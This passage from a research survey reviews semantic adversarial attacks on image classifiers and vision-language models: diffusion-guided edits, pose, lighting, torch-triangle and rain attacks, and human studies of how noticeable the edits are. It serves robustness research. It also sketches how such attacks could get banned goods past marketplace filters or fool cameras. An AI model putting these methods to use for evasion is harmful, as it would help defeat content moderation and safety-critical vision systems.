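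Reuse matters for real attackers because few deployed systems return a confidence for every class, and many would notice dozens of near-identical uploads. An attacker could search for a reusable instruction on a substitute classifier, then submit each picture only once. This might suit someone trying to get photographs of banned goods past an online marketplace's filter, since buyers care about the product and not the background. The seller might not even need an image editor, because an instruction such as "in front of a gravel quarry, in fog" can be carried out with a camera, unlike a change to a latent. Song and colleagues did not test photographs staged this way, and none of the documented evasions described earlier used written edits.

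The method is less useful to someone pirating video. Replacing the background of a boxing match would spoil it for viewers, and cropping the video is easier.

The attack looks more immediately useful to developers, who can query the model freely, see all its scores and read from the instructions which conditions make it fail. If one instruction makes the model fail on many photographs of the same class, that also suggests what kind of training pictures to collect.

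### Other ways to steer the generator

The other recent attacks still change the generator's internal numbers and differ mainly in how closely they stick to an original photograph. *SCA* (2024) adds guidance at each step to preserve the image's content. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the denoising steps, searches only the compressed latent, and again loosely limits how much the pixels can change.

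Jiang and colleagues' attack, APA, adapts the generator to each photograph before attacking. It borrows from preference alignment, in which developers adjust a generator to produce what people like. Here the attacker wants a picture that looks like the original but that the classifier gets wrong. Pursuing both goals at once tends to fail because ruining the picture is an easy way to cause an error, so APA pursues them one after the other. It first trains a small set of extra weights until the generator reproduces the photograph even from a disturbed latent. Then it searches for a latent whose picture a substitute classifier gets wrong, keeping every number in the latent within a fixed distance of its original value. To avoid overfitting to the substitute, it averages the gradient over the generator's rough predictions of the finished picture at different steps.

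Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared several of these attacks on the 1,000 photographs that most papers in this area use. The table gives the average accuracy of eleven classifiers under each attack. For every attack except their own, the images were made using a substitute classifier. FID is an automated score of how much a set of images differs from real photographs in its overall statistics, and lower is better.

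| Attack | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 |
| APA, estimated gradient | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA, exact gradient | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues, up to 720 queries | 12.1% | 59.6 |

APA is the strongest attack that needs no queries, but its exact version also has the worst FID of the attacks in the table. Chen, Cheng and colleagues do better on both measures by querying the attacked classifier, so their attacker must be able to submit hundreds of variations of one picture and see the scores. When they also steered the generator towards the classifier's second-ranked label, accuracy fell to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4. Such steering can introduce features of the wrong class.

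Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, do not need an original photograph. Their attack starts from noise and asks the generator for a picture of the correct class. After each denoising step, it nudges the unfinished picture $\bar x_{t-1}$ towards a wrong label $y_{\text{tar}}$ of the attacker's choice:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla\log p_f\big(y_{\text{tar}}\mid\bar x_{t-1}\big)$$

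Here $p_f$ is the classifier's probability for the wrong label, $s$ sets the strength of the nudge, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of randomness in the step. The remaining denoising steps smooth out whatever looks unnatural. The attacker can also supply a reference photograph, and the method blends in the parts that most influence the classifier. Huang and Tang report 97.6% success against ResNet-50 with full access, and an average of 51.2% for the same images on nine other classifiers. DiffAttack reached 87.0% and 45.6% in their tests.

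The guidance can add ordinary adversarial noise. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) compared pictures generated with and without the guidance of an earlier attack of this type, and found that it had only added a small perturbation to an otherwise normal picture. To prevent this, NatADiff computes the gradient over several rotated, cropped and shifted copies of the picture, which tends to cancel fine noise.

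NatADiff is meant to imitate the errors that classifiers make on real photographs. Collins and colleagues observe that these errors often come from misleading surroundings. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with open water may fail on a shark lying on sand. Their attack therefore steers the generator toward the overlap between the correct class and the wrong one, so that the picture contains some cues of both. This may make the errors more realistic, but it also makes the label less certain, because a person might reasonably choose either class and there is no original photograph to check against.

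In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a written description. The attack must generate a picture that fits the description but that the classifier does not recognize as fitting it. The description serves as the standard for the generated picture, as the original picture does in Hosseini and Poovendran's definition. Unlike Song and colleagues' sentences, which describe a change to a photograph, it describes the whole picture.

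Hu and colleagues found that the direction in which to push the picture changes as it forms, so an early push may be useless by the end. At each step, their method estimates the finished picture in one to four large denoising steps and computes the gradient from that estimate. It also applies the text to only part of the picture, which leaves the attack free to change the background. They count an attack as successful only if the attacked model's answer differs in concept from the description, according to a hierarchy of labels. This excludes confusions between similar classes, but people still have to judge whether the picture fits its description.

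## Changing the pose, light or weather of a scene

Image-editing software can add fog to a photo of a truck, but attackers can't add it to a real scene. They can control some attributes of a real scene, such as the angle of an object or the direction of a lamp, but have to wait for others, such as rain or daylight. A computer search for the worst case can vary any attribute, whether or not attackers control it. The result shows what attackers could achieve only if they control the attribute that was varied. Otherwise, it mainly concerns reliability.

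### Turning a rendered object

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how often a classifier recognizes a familiar object that can appear at any angle and distance. They rendered images from detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, including a school bus, a fire engine and a park bench. They used a plain background so that the classifier could not guess the object from its surroundings. In 36 ordinary views of each object, the classifier Inception-v3 gave the right label 83% of the time, compared with 77% on ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the images did not prevent it from recognizing the objects.

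Six numbers set the pose. Yaw turns the object left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. The other three numbers move it across the picture, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. The renderer stores the object's surface as a set of points and moves each point $v$ to

$$v'=R_y\,R_p\,R_r\,v+T$$

where the three matrices $R$ carry out the rotations and $T$ is the shift. The search drew all six numbers at random, rendered the object, recorded the classifier's answer, and repeated this many times.

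For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of poses, and accuracy stayed low in bright, medium and dim light. The random poses included objects upside down and far away, and the classifier did better when the object was close, so these results don't mean that it failed on 97% of the views a person would recognize. Alcorn and colleagues found many misclassified views in which people can recognize the object, but they give no figure, and they call the task of classifying an arbitrary pose ill-posed.

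They also took poses that the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels was typically enough to cause an error. The starting poses came from the random search, so many were probably unusual already. The classifier may well still be right about an ordinary front view after a larger turn.

To get a particular wrong label, Alcorn and colleagues took the best of 300 random poses and improved it with an estimated gradient. Their main renderer could not supply a gradient, so they nudged each number $w_i$ slightly up and down and compared the losses:

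$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\approx\frac{L(w_i+h/2)-L(w_i-h/2)}{h}$$

This gradient search reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts on the median target, compared with 78% for random search. Engstrom and colleagues had found that gradients did not help when they rotated flat pictures, but here the search began from a good pose. The targets were the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often for each object, so an attacker might not be able to produce every label.

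Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled AlexNet. However, they also found that AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the transfer rate is hardly evidence of anything beyond that general failure. The result for YOLOv3, a program that locates objects in a scene, is more informative. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had classified correctly.

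The problem also occurs with real objects. Alcorn and colleagues filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and found frames that Inception-v3 misclassified. They also collected 150 misclassified photographs from the internet and rebuilt the scenes with 3D models. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the classifier misclassified 98.3% of the rebuilt versions too.

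Whether an attacker can exploit a change of pose depends on the object. A seller of banned goods can photograph an item from different angles until a picture gets past the marketplace's filter. An attacker is unlikely to overturn a school bus to confuse a camera, but buses do overturn, and self-driving cars have to handle that situation.

### Pose attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model handles pictures and text together. CLIP, the basis of many such models, has one encoder for pictures and another for text. Its developers trained the two so that a picture and a fitting caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture $I$, CLIP compares it with a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities $s_k$ into probabilities:

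$$p(t_k\mid I)=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Models such as LLaVA and BLIP-2 pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which can then caption the image or answer questions about it.

In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked such models by changing an object's pose in a single photograph. Their program cuts out the object, fills in the background behind it, and builds a rough 3D model from the one visible side. It then rotates, moves or resizes the object and blends it back into the scene. As in the earlier experiment, the search is over six numbers.

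The search method, CMA-ES, needs only the model's outputs. It draws a batch of settings around a central guess, scores them, moves the centre towards the best ones, and adjusts the spread of the next batch. OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 lost 65% to 80% of their performance at recognizing objects in the resulting pictures. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, lost nearly half of its performance at captioning and answering questions.

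A photograph does not show the back of an object, so the program has to generate it, and a model might fail because the generated side looks wrong. Ruan and colleagues tried to prevent this by training another network to score how natural the pictures look and making the search favour high scores. They also report reproducing some of the poses with real objects, which is a better check because a real object has no generated side.

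### Aiming a lamp

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, searched over the lighting of a photograph. They placed three imaginary lamps in the picture, each with a position $c_i$, a brightness $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$. The light at a point $z$ is the sum

$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-c_i\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

so each lamp is brightest at its centre and fades with distance. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph under this light. As each position takes two numbers, the search has twelve to set, and it may try up to 4,000 versions of a photograph.

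Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, use a single triangle of coloured light, which an attacker can make with a torch. Three of its nine numbers set the colour. Another three place a circle in the picture and set its radius $r$, and the last three are angles $\phi_i$ that put the corners of the triangle on the circle:

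$$x_i=x+r\sin\phi_i,\qquad y_i=y+r\cos\phi_i$$

The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture. With nine numbers to set, an attacker can also hide little of the noise that complicates attacks inside an image generator.

The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 50 random triangles, scores them on the attacked model, mixes the numbers of the better ones, changes a few at random, and repeats this for up to 200 rounds. Writing $p_y$ for the probability of the correct label, it looks for the triangle that makes

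$$\log p_y-H(p)$$

as low as possible. The entropy $H(p)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels, so the search favours triangles that leave the model confused as well as wrong. It stops as soon as the correct label no longer comes first.

The table shows the accuracy of four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The models chose among 80 labels. All the altered pictures were made by editing image files, and the rain row comes from an attack described below.

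| Picture | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Random relighting | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Relighting chosen by search | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Rain chosen by search | 35% | 42% | 58% | 54% |
| Coloured triangle chosen by search | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

Zhao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 82% against OpenAI CLIP, but this figure is the fall in accuracy in percentage points, from 93% to 11%. The fall is about 88% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly.

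The row for random relighting helps to separate poor reliability from the effect of an attack. OpenCLIP lost 26 percentage points when Liu and colleagues chose the lamps at random, and another 25 when they searched for the worst lamps. The first loss is closer to what a user might suffer by chance, while the additional loss is what an attacker gains by choosing the lamps. But some of the first loss may come from redrawing the pictures rather than the new lighting. GPT-4o, which scored how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale, gave the unaltered photographs 3.65 and the randomly relit ones between 2.2 and 2.6. Zhao and colleagues include no random triangles in their main comparison, so we don't know how much of their attack's effect depends on careful aiming.

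The edited triangles may also be stronger than real ones. The program lays a half-transparent colour over the picture, which can darken it, whereas a torch can only add light.

Zhao and colleagues tested their attack in real scenes. They filmed an object with a phone on a tripod, ran the search on frames from the video, and cut the resulting triangle out of paper using a protractor. They then shone a torch through the hole and a sheet of coloured plastic, and filmed the object again for five to seven seconds. The search used only colours that the available sheets produced on camera. The light stays steady, unlike the flickering light that some attacks use against video classifiers.

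For classification, they report the share of video frames that the model got wrong in example videos, but no overall rate. The attack worked better against EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than against OpenAI CLIP, whereas on edited pictures OpenAI CLIP had been the easiest to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest. With so few real objects, this difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to use the table to predict the effect of a real torch.

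For captioning and question answering, the evidence from real scenes consists of individual examples. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. Zhao and colleagues selected frames that had produced wrong captions, so the examples show that such errors can happen but not how often.

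An attacker does control a torch, which costs little, works from a distance and leaves no trace once switched off. The preparation is harder, because the attacker must film the scene from roughly the camera's position and search for a triangle that fools the model, using a copy of it or a similar one. This is feasible against a system that uses OpenCLIP, which is open source. Daylight can also wash out the triangle, and anyone nearby can see it. Attacking a stop sign this way is still more complicated than covering it with a bag.

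### Waiting for rain

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, searched for rain that makes the same models fail on the same 300 photographs. The first stage mixes a fixed layer of rain $R$ into the photograph $I$:

$$I^{(1)}=(1-w)\,I+w\,R$$

The rain stage has only one adjustable parameter, the weight $w$, which can range from 0.02 to 0.7. At 0.7, the rain contributes more than twice as much as the photograph, although the search is penalized for changing the picture's appearance too much. In one set of tests on Meta-CLIP, this stage fooled the model on at most 12.7% of pictures.

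The second stage keeps this weight and uses CMA-ES to set the rain's brightness and density, and the length, width, direction and blur of its streaks. It also places lamps like those in Liu and colleagues' attack and multiplies the brightness of each point by $0.5+0.5F$, where $F$ is the light from the lamps, so a point that no lamp reaches drops to half its brightness. CMA-ES searches for settings that make a wrong label outscore the correct one by a set margin while keeping the picture's structure and overall brightness close to the original.

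The researchers repeated the attack without each of its parts. The figures are the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 62 | 56 | 40 | 39 |
| Without the lighting changes | 36 | 45 | 31 | 27 |
| Without the detailed raindrops | 12 | 17 | 13 | 20 |

The streaks account for most of the attack's effect. In Hu, Chen and colleagues' results, removing the lighting weakened the attack most on OpenCLIP, the smallest of the four models, although they conclude that the lighting matters mainly for the larger ones.

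The researchers also tried both 2026 attacks on models that answer questions, reusing the pictures they had made against CLIP. A version of GPT-4 marked the answers, and the table gives the share it marked correct.

| Model | Unaltered | Rain | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 38% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 37% | 26% |
| OpenFlamingo | 45% | 14% | 3% |
| BLIP-2, OpenAI CLIP encoder | 63% | 30% | 6% |
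| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP encoder | 54% | 22% | 10% |
| InstructBLIP | 68% | 38% | 15% |

Each of these six models contains an image encoder from one of the attacked CLIP versions, so the test mainly shows that errors in the encoder carry over into the answers, although both papers present it as transfer from one task to another. An attack might be much less effective on a system with a different encoder. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and neither paper tests a leading commercial model of 2026.

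Caption scores also fell, from 70–79 out of 100 to 43–56 in the rain and 42–59 under the triangle. These scores are harder to interpret. In the rain test, the marker compared each caption with ones people had written for the dry photograph, and also deducted points for hesitant wording. A model could therefore lose points without making a mistake, for example by mentioning the heavy rain or writing that the animal "might" be a sheep.

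All the rain was synthetic, and no attacker could reproduce the worst case outdoors, because nobody can choose the direction and density of real rain streaks or place the lamps to match. Some rain-like images do make these models fail, which matters if the models are used in cars. But the comparison includes no randomly chosen rain, so the results don't show how often ordinary rain would cause failures.

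An attacker who can choose the moment is in a better position. Suppose that the model fails in a share $q$ of rainy moments and that the attacker can pick from $n$ independent ones. The chance that at least one of them will serve is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=5\%$ and $n=20$, this is about 64%. Someone who wants to get past an unattended camera could therefore wait for bad weather. To know when the model was failing, they would have to run a copy of it on pictures taken from nearly the same spot. Otherwise they could only guess, for example by choosing a wet night. A driver can't choose the moment, so the relevant number for a driver is $q$.

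Anyone who uploads a file can add the rain with an editing program, so for that attacker the worst-case figures apply directly.

### Misleading labels and difficult photographs

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on several kinds of images that confuse vision-language models. These kinds differ in who controls the confusing attribute.

- RTA-100 contains 1,000 real photographs of objects with a misleading printed or handwritten label attached, such as the word "dog" on something else. An attacker needs only pen and paper for this. The researchers also added misleading words to ordinary photographs with a computer.
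- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that standard classifiers got wrong, although people get about 90% right. Nobody made these pictures difficult on purpose, so they test reliability.
- The last set contains generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. A genetic algorithm searched for descriptions, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day, whose pictures fooled a classifier. Someone who uploads pictures could do this, but a person standing in front of a camera could not.

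The models had to classify the pictures, outline an object, and answer questions. CLIP did worst on the generated animals, classifying 38.25% correctly. SigLIP2, a newer model with a similar design, was the most robust overall on all three tasks. BLIP-2 coped fairly well with misleading text but was poor at outlining objects. The researchers left it out of the classification test because it does not classify by comparing captions.

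Six of the models were versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further to resist small pixel changes. They did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, with 34.17% correct on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading labels. Jia and colleagues report that the six models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was comparable to ordinary CLIP's, so a general loss of accuracy does not fully explain the result. Earlier adversarially trained models had gained almost nothing against colour shifts and rotations, but here the training seems to have made the models less robust.

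Heat maps of what influenced each answer offer a partial explanation. When a picture contained misleading text, ordinary CLIP's attention moved from the object to the words. The specially trained versions had smoother maps but still relied on the text. This makes sense because training a model to ignore faint noise doesn't train it to ignore a big, clear pattern such as a word in large letters.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the weakness. The classifier used to search for the animal descriptions may have resembled some tested models more than others, which would put the similar ones at a disadvantage. SigLIP2 also differs from CLIP in both training data and training method, so the audit cannot show which made it more robust. To test object outlining and question answering, the researchers mostly attached extra components to a fixed image encoder, and they acknowledge that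 complete systems may behave differently.

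## Whether people notice the changes

Papers on semantic attacks often claim that people will not notice the edits. Fazlija and colleagues tested this for six attacks, including five discussed earlier, by asking 346 people how real the pictures looked. The participants noticed the edits made by all six attacks.

The study uses a stricter definition than Hosseini and Poovendran's, which required only that people keep the label and the model lose it. It starts from a photograph $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the model $f$ gets right. An edit that no norm bound limits turns $x$ into $x'$. Write $h(x)$ for the label that people most often give $x$, and $r$ and $r'$ for how real people on average rate the unaltered and the altered pictures. Then $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if

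$$h(x')=h(x),\qquad f(x')\neq h(x'),\qquad |r'-r|\le\Delta$$

The three conditions are that people's most common label stays the same, the model gives a different label, and altered pictures seem about as real as unaltered ones, within a tolerance $\Delta$. A magenta frog meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Realism is relative to the dataset the photographs come from. Many ImageNet photographs are old and badly lit, so an altered picture can look that way and still count as realistic.

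The third condition concerns averages, so a study can test whether an attack meets it but can hardly do so for a single picture. It is also the only condition that Fazlija and colleagues tested with human participants, who never had to name the object.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Researchers usually test whether two averages differ. They assume that there is no difference and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, they call the difference significant. Otherwise they have only failed to find a difference, perhaps because they asked too few people. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often mistake this failure for evidence that no difference exists. If studies of adversarial examples made the same mistake, the easiest way to show that an attack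 is imperceptible would be to run a small, careless study.

No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. Let $D$ be the average rating of the real pictures minus that of the altered ones. Fazlija and colleagues had people rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and treated gaps of up to 0.2 points as practically no difference. The researcher then has to reject two claims: that $D$ is −0.2 or lower, and that it is 0.2 or higher. If $s$ is the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves $D$, the two one-sided tests use

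$$t_L=\frac{D+0.2}{s},\qquad t_U=\frac{D-0.2}{s}$$

In a large sample, $t_L$ must be above about 1.64 and $t_U$ below about −1.64. The researcher may call the two kinds of picture equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Suppose real pictures average 0.90 and altered ones 0.82, so $D=0.08$. These means and the two studies in the table are invented. The studies differ only in how precisely they measure the gap.

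| Invented study | $s$ | $D/s$ | $t_L$ | $t_U$ | Usual test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.04 | 2.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 | Significant difference | Equivalent |
| Small | 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.8 | −1.2 | No difference found | Undecided |

The large study shows that the difference is real but negligible. The small study detects no difference, but that does not mean people cannot tell the pictures apart, because the true gap could easily be larger than 0.2.

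Fazlija and colleagues use a more complicated calculation because ratings by the same person tend to resemble each other, as do ratings of the same picture. They fit a statistical model that accounts for both before running the two tests.

They chose the margin of 0.2 by simulation. For each of their first three experiments, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. In the most variable experiment, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or 0.18 either side of the midpoint. The margin therefore reflects how noisy the ratings are, and is little help in judging how large a gap would matter to an attacker. Lakens also recommends fixing the margin in advance, which the researchers could not do for those three experiments. Neither point affects the verdicts, because none of the gaps was close to 0.2.

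### The participants and the pictures

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants online, with a separate group for each attack. Everyone had to pass a colour-blindness test without a mistake, since many of the edits change colours. They then saw six pairs of pictures and had to pick out the edited one in at least five. The main task included three badly corrupted pictures and three pictures with written instructions on them, to catch people who were not paying attention. Of the 128 people who accepted the invitation to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the picture-pair test, 5 failed the attention checks, and another 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which left 74.

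Each remaining participant rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time and in random order. The pictures came from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the researchers had picked by hand. Each showed a single ImageNet object and no obvious editing, and the target model classified it correctly with high confidence. The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 4/255.

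Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. The simplest colour attack is Hosseini and Poovendran's shift of hue and saturation, which the study calls "SemAdv". It is unrelated to SemanticAdv, Qiu and colleagues' attack on face recognition. The other two colour attacks are Bhattad and colleagues' colouring network, which the study calls "cAdv", and Natural Color Fool. The diffusion attacks are DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP. AdvPP adapts a diffusion model to the original photograph and then uses it to generate pictures that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

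### How real the pictures looked

The second column gives the number of photographs that each attack altered successfully, calculated from its success rate.

| Attack | Successes out of 2,966 | Altered, mean rating | Real, mean rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift ("SemAdv") | 422 (14.2%) | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| Colouring network ("cAdv") | 914 (30.8%) | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
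| Natural Color Fool | 2,736 (92.2%) | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 (45.2%) | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 241 (8.1%) | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 1,270 (42.8%) | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Each easily passed the lower half, since nobody rated altered pictures as more real than real ones, but failed the upper half with a p-value of 1.000. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that two things differ, but a p-value this close to 1 means that the opposite one-sided test would give a p-value close to 0. The ratings therefore show that the gaps exceed 0.2, and the smallest gap is more than five times that.

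Natural Color Fool often coloured the whole picture garishly, while the colouring network left conspicuous patches. DiffAttack smoothed textures unnaturally and garbled any writing. ACA produced essentially new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. AdvPP, which sharpened edges slightly and distorted the background, was the hardest to spot. The participants shown its images also trusted the real photographs less and took about 24 minutes to finish the study, compared with 18 or 19 for most of the other groups.

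However, AdvPP rarely worked. Fazlija and colleagues ran a seventh study on a variant of the attack that had won a 2021 competition, which makes its pictures on other models and relies on transfer. Its gap was 1.01 points, slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but it fooled the target on only 108 photographs and also failed the equivalence test. The researchers conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how imperceptible it is. But ranking all seven attacks by success rate and by gap gives similar orders, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Seven attacks is a small sample, but those that fooled this model more often tended to be more visible.

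Attacking a robust model probably made the edits more visible. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool a robust network reliably. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that their pictures had stronger colours than the examples printed in the original papers. They suggest that the robust target may be one reason, and that the original papers may have chosen flattering examples. They also found almost no relationship between how real a picture looked and how many of four other classifiers it fooled, and they take this as a sign that their finding does not depend on the target. However, they made all of these pictures against the same robust model. Testing how visible the attacks are against an ordinary model would require making new pictures against one and showing them to people.

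Bhattad and colleagues had run a similar test on their colouring network in 2019, with a very different result. Workers saw an altered picture next to its original for three seconds and had to choose the realistic one. They chose the altered one 47.6% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The ordinary target networks and the short viewing time may each explain part of the difference. Careless workers may also explain some of it, because random clicking moves the score towards 50% and makes the attack look better. Bhattad and colleagues excluded people who finished in under 30 seconds, but the later study screened its participants much more thoroughly.

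An attack's strength also affects how noticeable its changes are. When Qiu and colleagues made faces that only had to pass a looser verification threshold, people preferred the altered face to the original in 45% of trials, compared with 39% at the strict threshold.

### Asking a model instead

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, which could rate all the pictures from one attack for at most about $5. They gave it similar instructions and the same scale. The last column counts a rating as correct if it was positive for a real picture or negative for an altered one.

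| Pictures | People, mean | GPT-4o, mean | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.59 to 1.03 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| Colouring network | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o's ratings matched people's for the crude edits, but on average it rated AdvPP's pictures as real. It is therefore useful only as a first filter. If it consistently flags an attack's pictures, people will probably notice them too, and a human study is unnecessary. Otherwise, the researcher still needs human ratings. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might catch more, but researchers would first have to check it against human ratings.

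Automatic quality scores did worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them by giving each attack points for its rank on every score. Natural Color Fool, the most visible attack, came first with 31 points, followed by AdvPP with 17 and ACA last with 11. Natural Color Fool also did best, and AdvPP worst, on the one score of the eight that is closely related to FID, which is often used to compare diffusion attacks.

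This reversal may be partly due to which pictures each set contained. Such scores compare a set of altered pictures with the whole set of real ones. Natural Color Fool had altered nearly every photograph, so its set showed nearly the same objects as the originals. AdvPP's set had only 241 pictures and must have lacked many of those objects, which would worsen its score even if every edit were perfect. Comparing each set with only its own originals would be fairer.

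The researchers compared pictures one by one, using 15 scores that measure how close an altered picture is to its original. The best of these, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for the hue and saturation shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack. For pictures from the other four attacks, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.14, so TOPIQ was little help in predicting which of those pictures people would find convincing.

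### A modified picture need not be a suspicious one

Participants knew they were looking for edits. The researchers advertised the study by asking people how good they were at detecting modified images, altered half the pictures, and kept a leaderboard of the best scores. The check with six pairs had also removed people who were bad at the task, although adding seven of them back barely changed the results. Somebody scrolling past the same pictures on a website would presumably notice less.

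The instructions also defined "modified" broadly enough to include applying a social-media filter or turning a photograph grey. People see filtered photographs every day, so a picture can deserve a rating of −2 without making anyone suspect an attack. A seller could probably post a tinted product photograph without putting buyers off. But a guard at a face-recognition camera would immediately notice a face with patches of the wrong colour.

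The result changes very little for a pirate or a spammer, whose audience tolerates visible editing. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* that any input that fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential threat. By that standard, the attacks need to meet only the first two conditions of the definition. The ratings of realness don't measure whether people would still give the pictures their original labels.

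### Whether people still name the same object

In a few studies, people labelled the altered pictures. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) attacked classifiers with pictures of ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object, made by the image generator StyleGAN. The attack altered either the generator's style settings, which causes coarse changes, or the noise that supplies fine detail. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 pictures, and the majority chose the correct label for 99.7% of the noise edits and 98.7% of the style edits.

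*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) had 60 people label 200 pictures from ten classes. They correctly labeled 94% of the altered photographs but only 70% of the pictures the attack generated from scratch. All of those generated pictures had fooled the classifier, so people also failed to recognize the intended object in 30% of the attack's apparent successes.

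Song, Kushman and colleagues also generated handwritten digits from scratch, to fool two classifiers with proven resistance to small pixel changes. Five workers labeled each picture and could answer that it was none of the ten digits. The majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. The majority was right about 99.6% of real digits, so careless workers do not explain the shortfall. The rates were by far the lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. The researchers rightly counted an attack as successful only if people had confirmed the label.

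| Pictures | People gave the intended label |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN scenes and objects, noise edits | 99.7% |
| StyleGAN scenes and objects, style edits | 98.7% |
| Altered photographs, ten classes | 94% |
| Generated digits | 86.6% and 88.8% |
| Generated pictures, ten classes | 70% |

Adversarial images made by editing a real photograph seem more likely to still match their label than images generated from scratch, presumably because the photograph shows the right object before the attack begins. But many of Shapira and colleagues' edited faces no longer looked like the same person.

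A majority vote can also hide disagreement among annotators. *Defuse* (2021), which searches generated digits for a classifier's mistakes, measured how many annotators agreed with the majority. Agreement was slightly lower for digits from the regions where the classifier failed, so some of its mistakes were on pictures that people found ambiguous.

All of these tests used labels that anyone can tell apart. Song, Kushman and colleagues chose digits and the sex of faces for this reason, and considered even the ten classes of CIFAR-10 too ambiguous for their workers. The correct label is most likely to change in ImageNet, but nobody seems to have measured how often the six attacks change it there. Fazlija and colleagues have published all 6,924 altered pictures from those attacks, so the experiment would be easy to run. Few people can choose among 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, but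 most could say whether a recoloured fruit is an orange.

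## Neighbouring video frames that a classifier gets wrong

Almost every experiment described so far altered a picture or built a scene, so people might not give the result the same label. Ordinary video mostly avoids this problem because neighbouring frames of a dog usually show it in nearly the same position.

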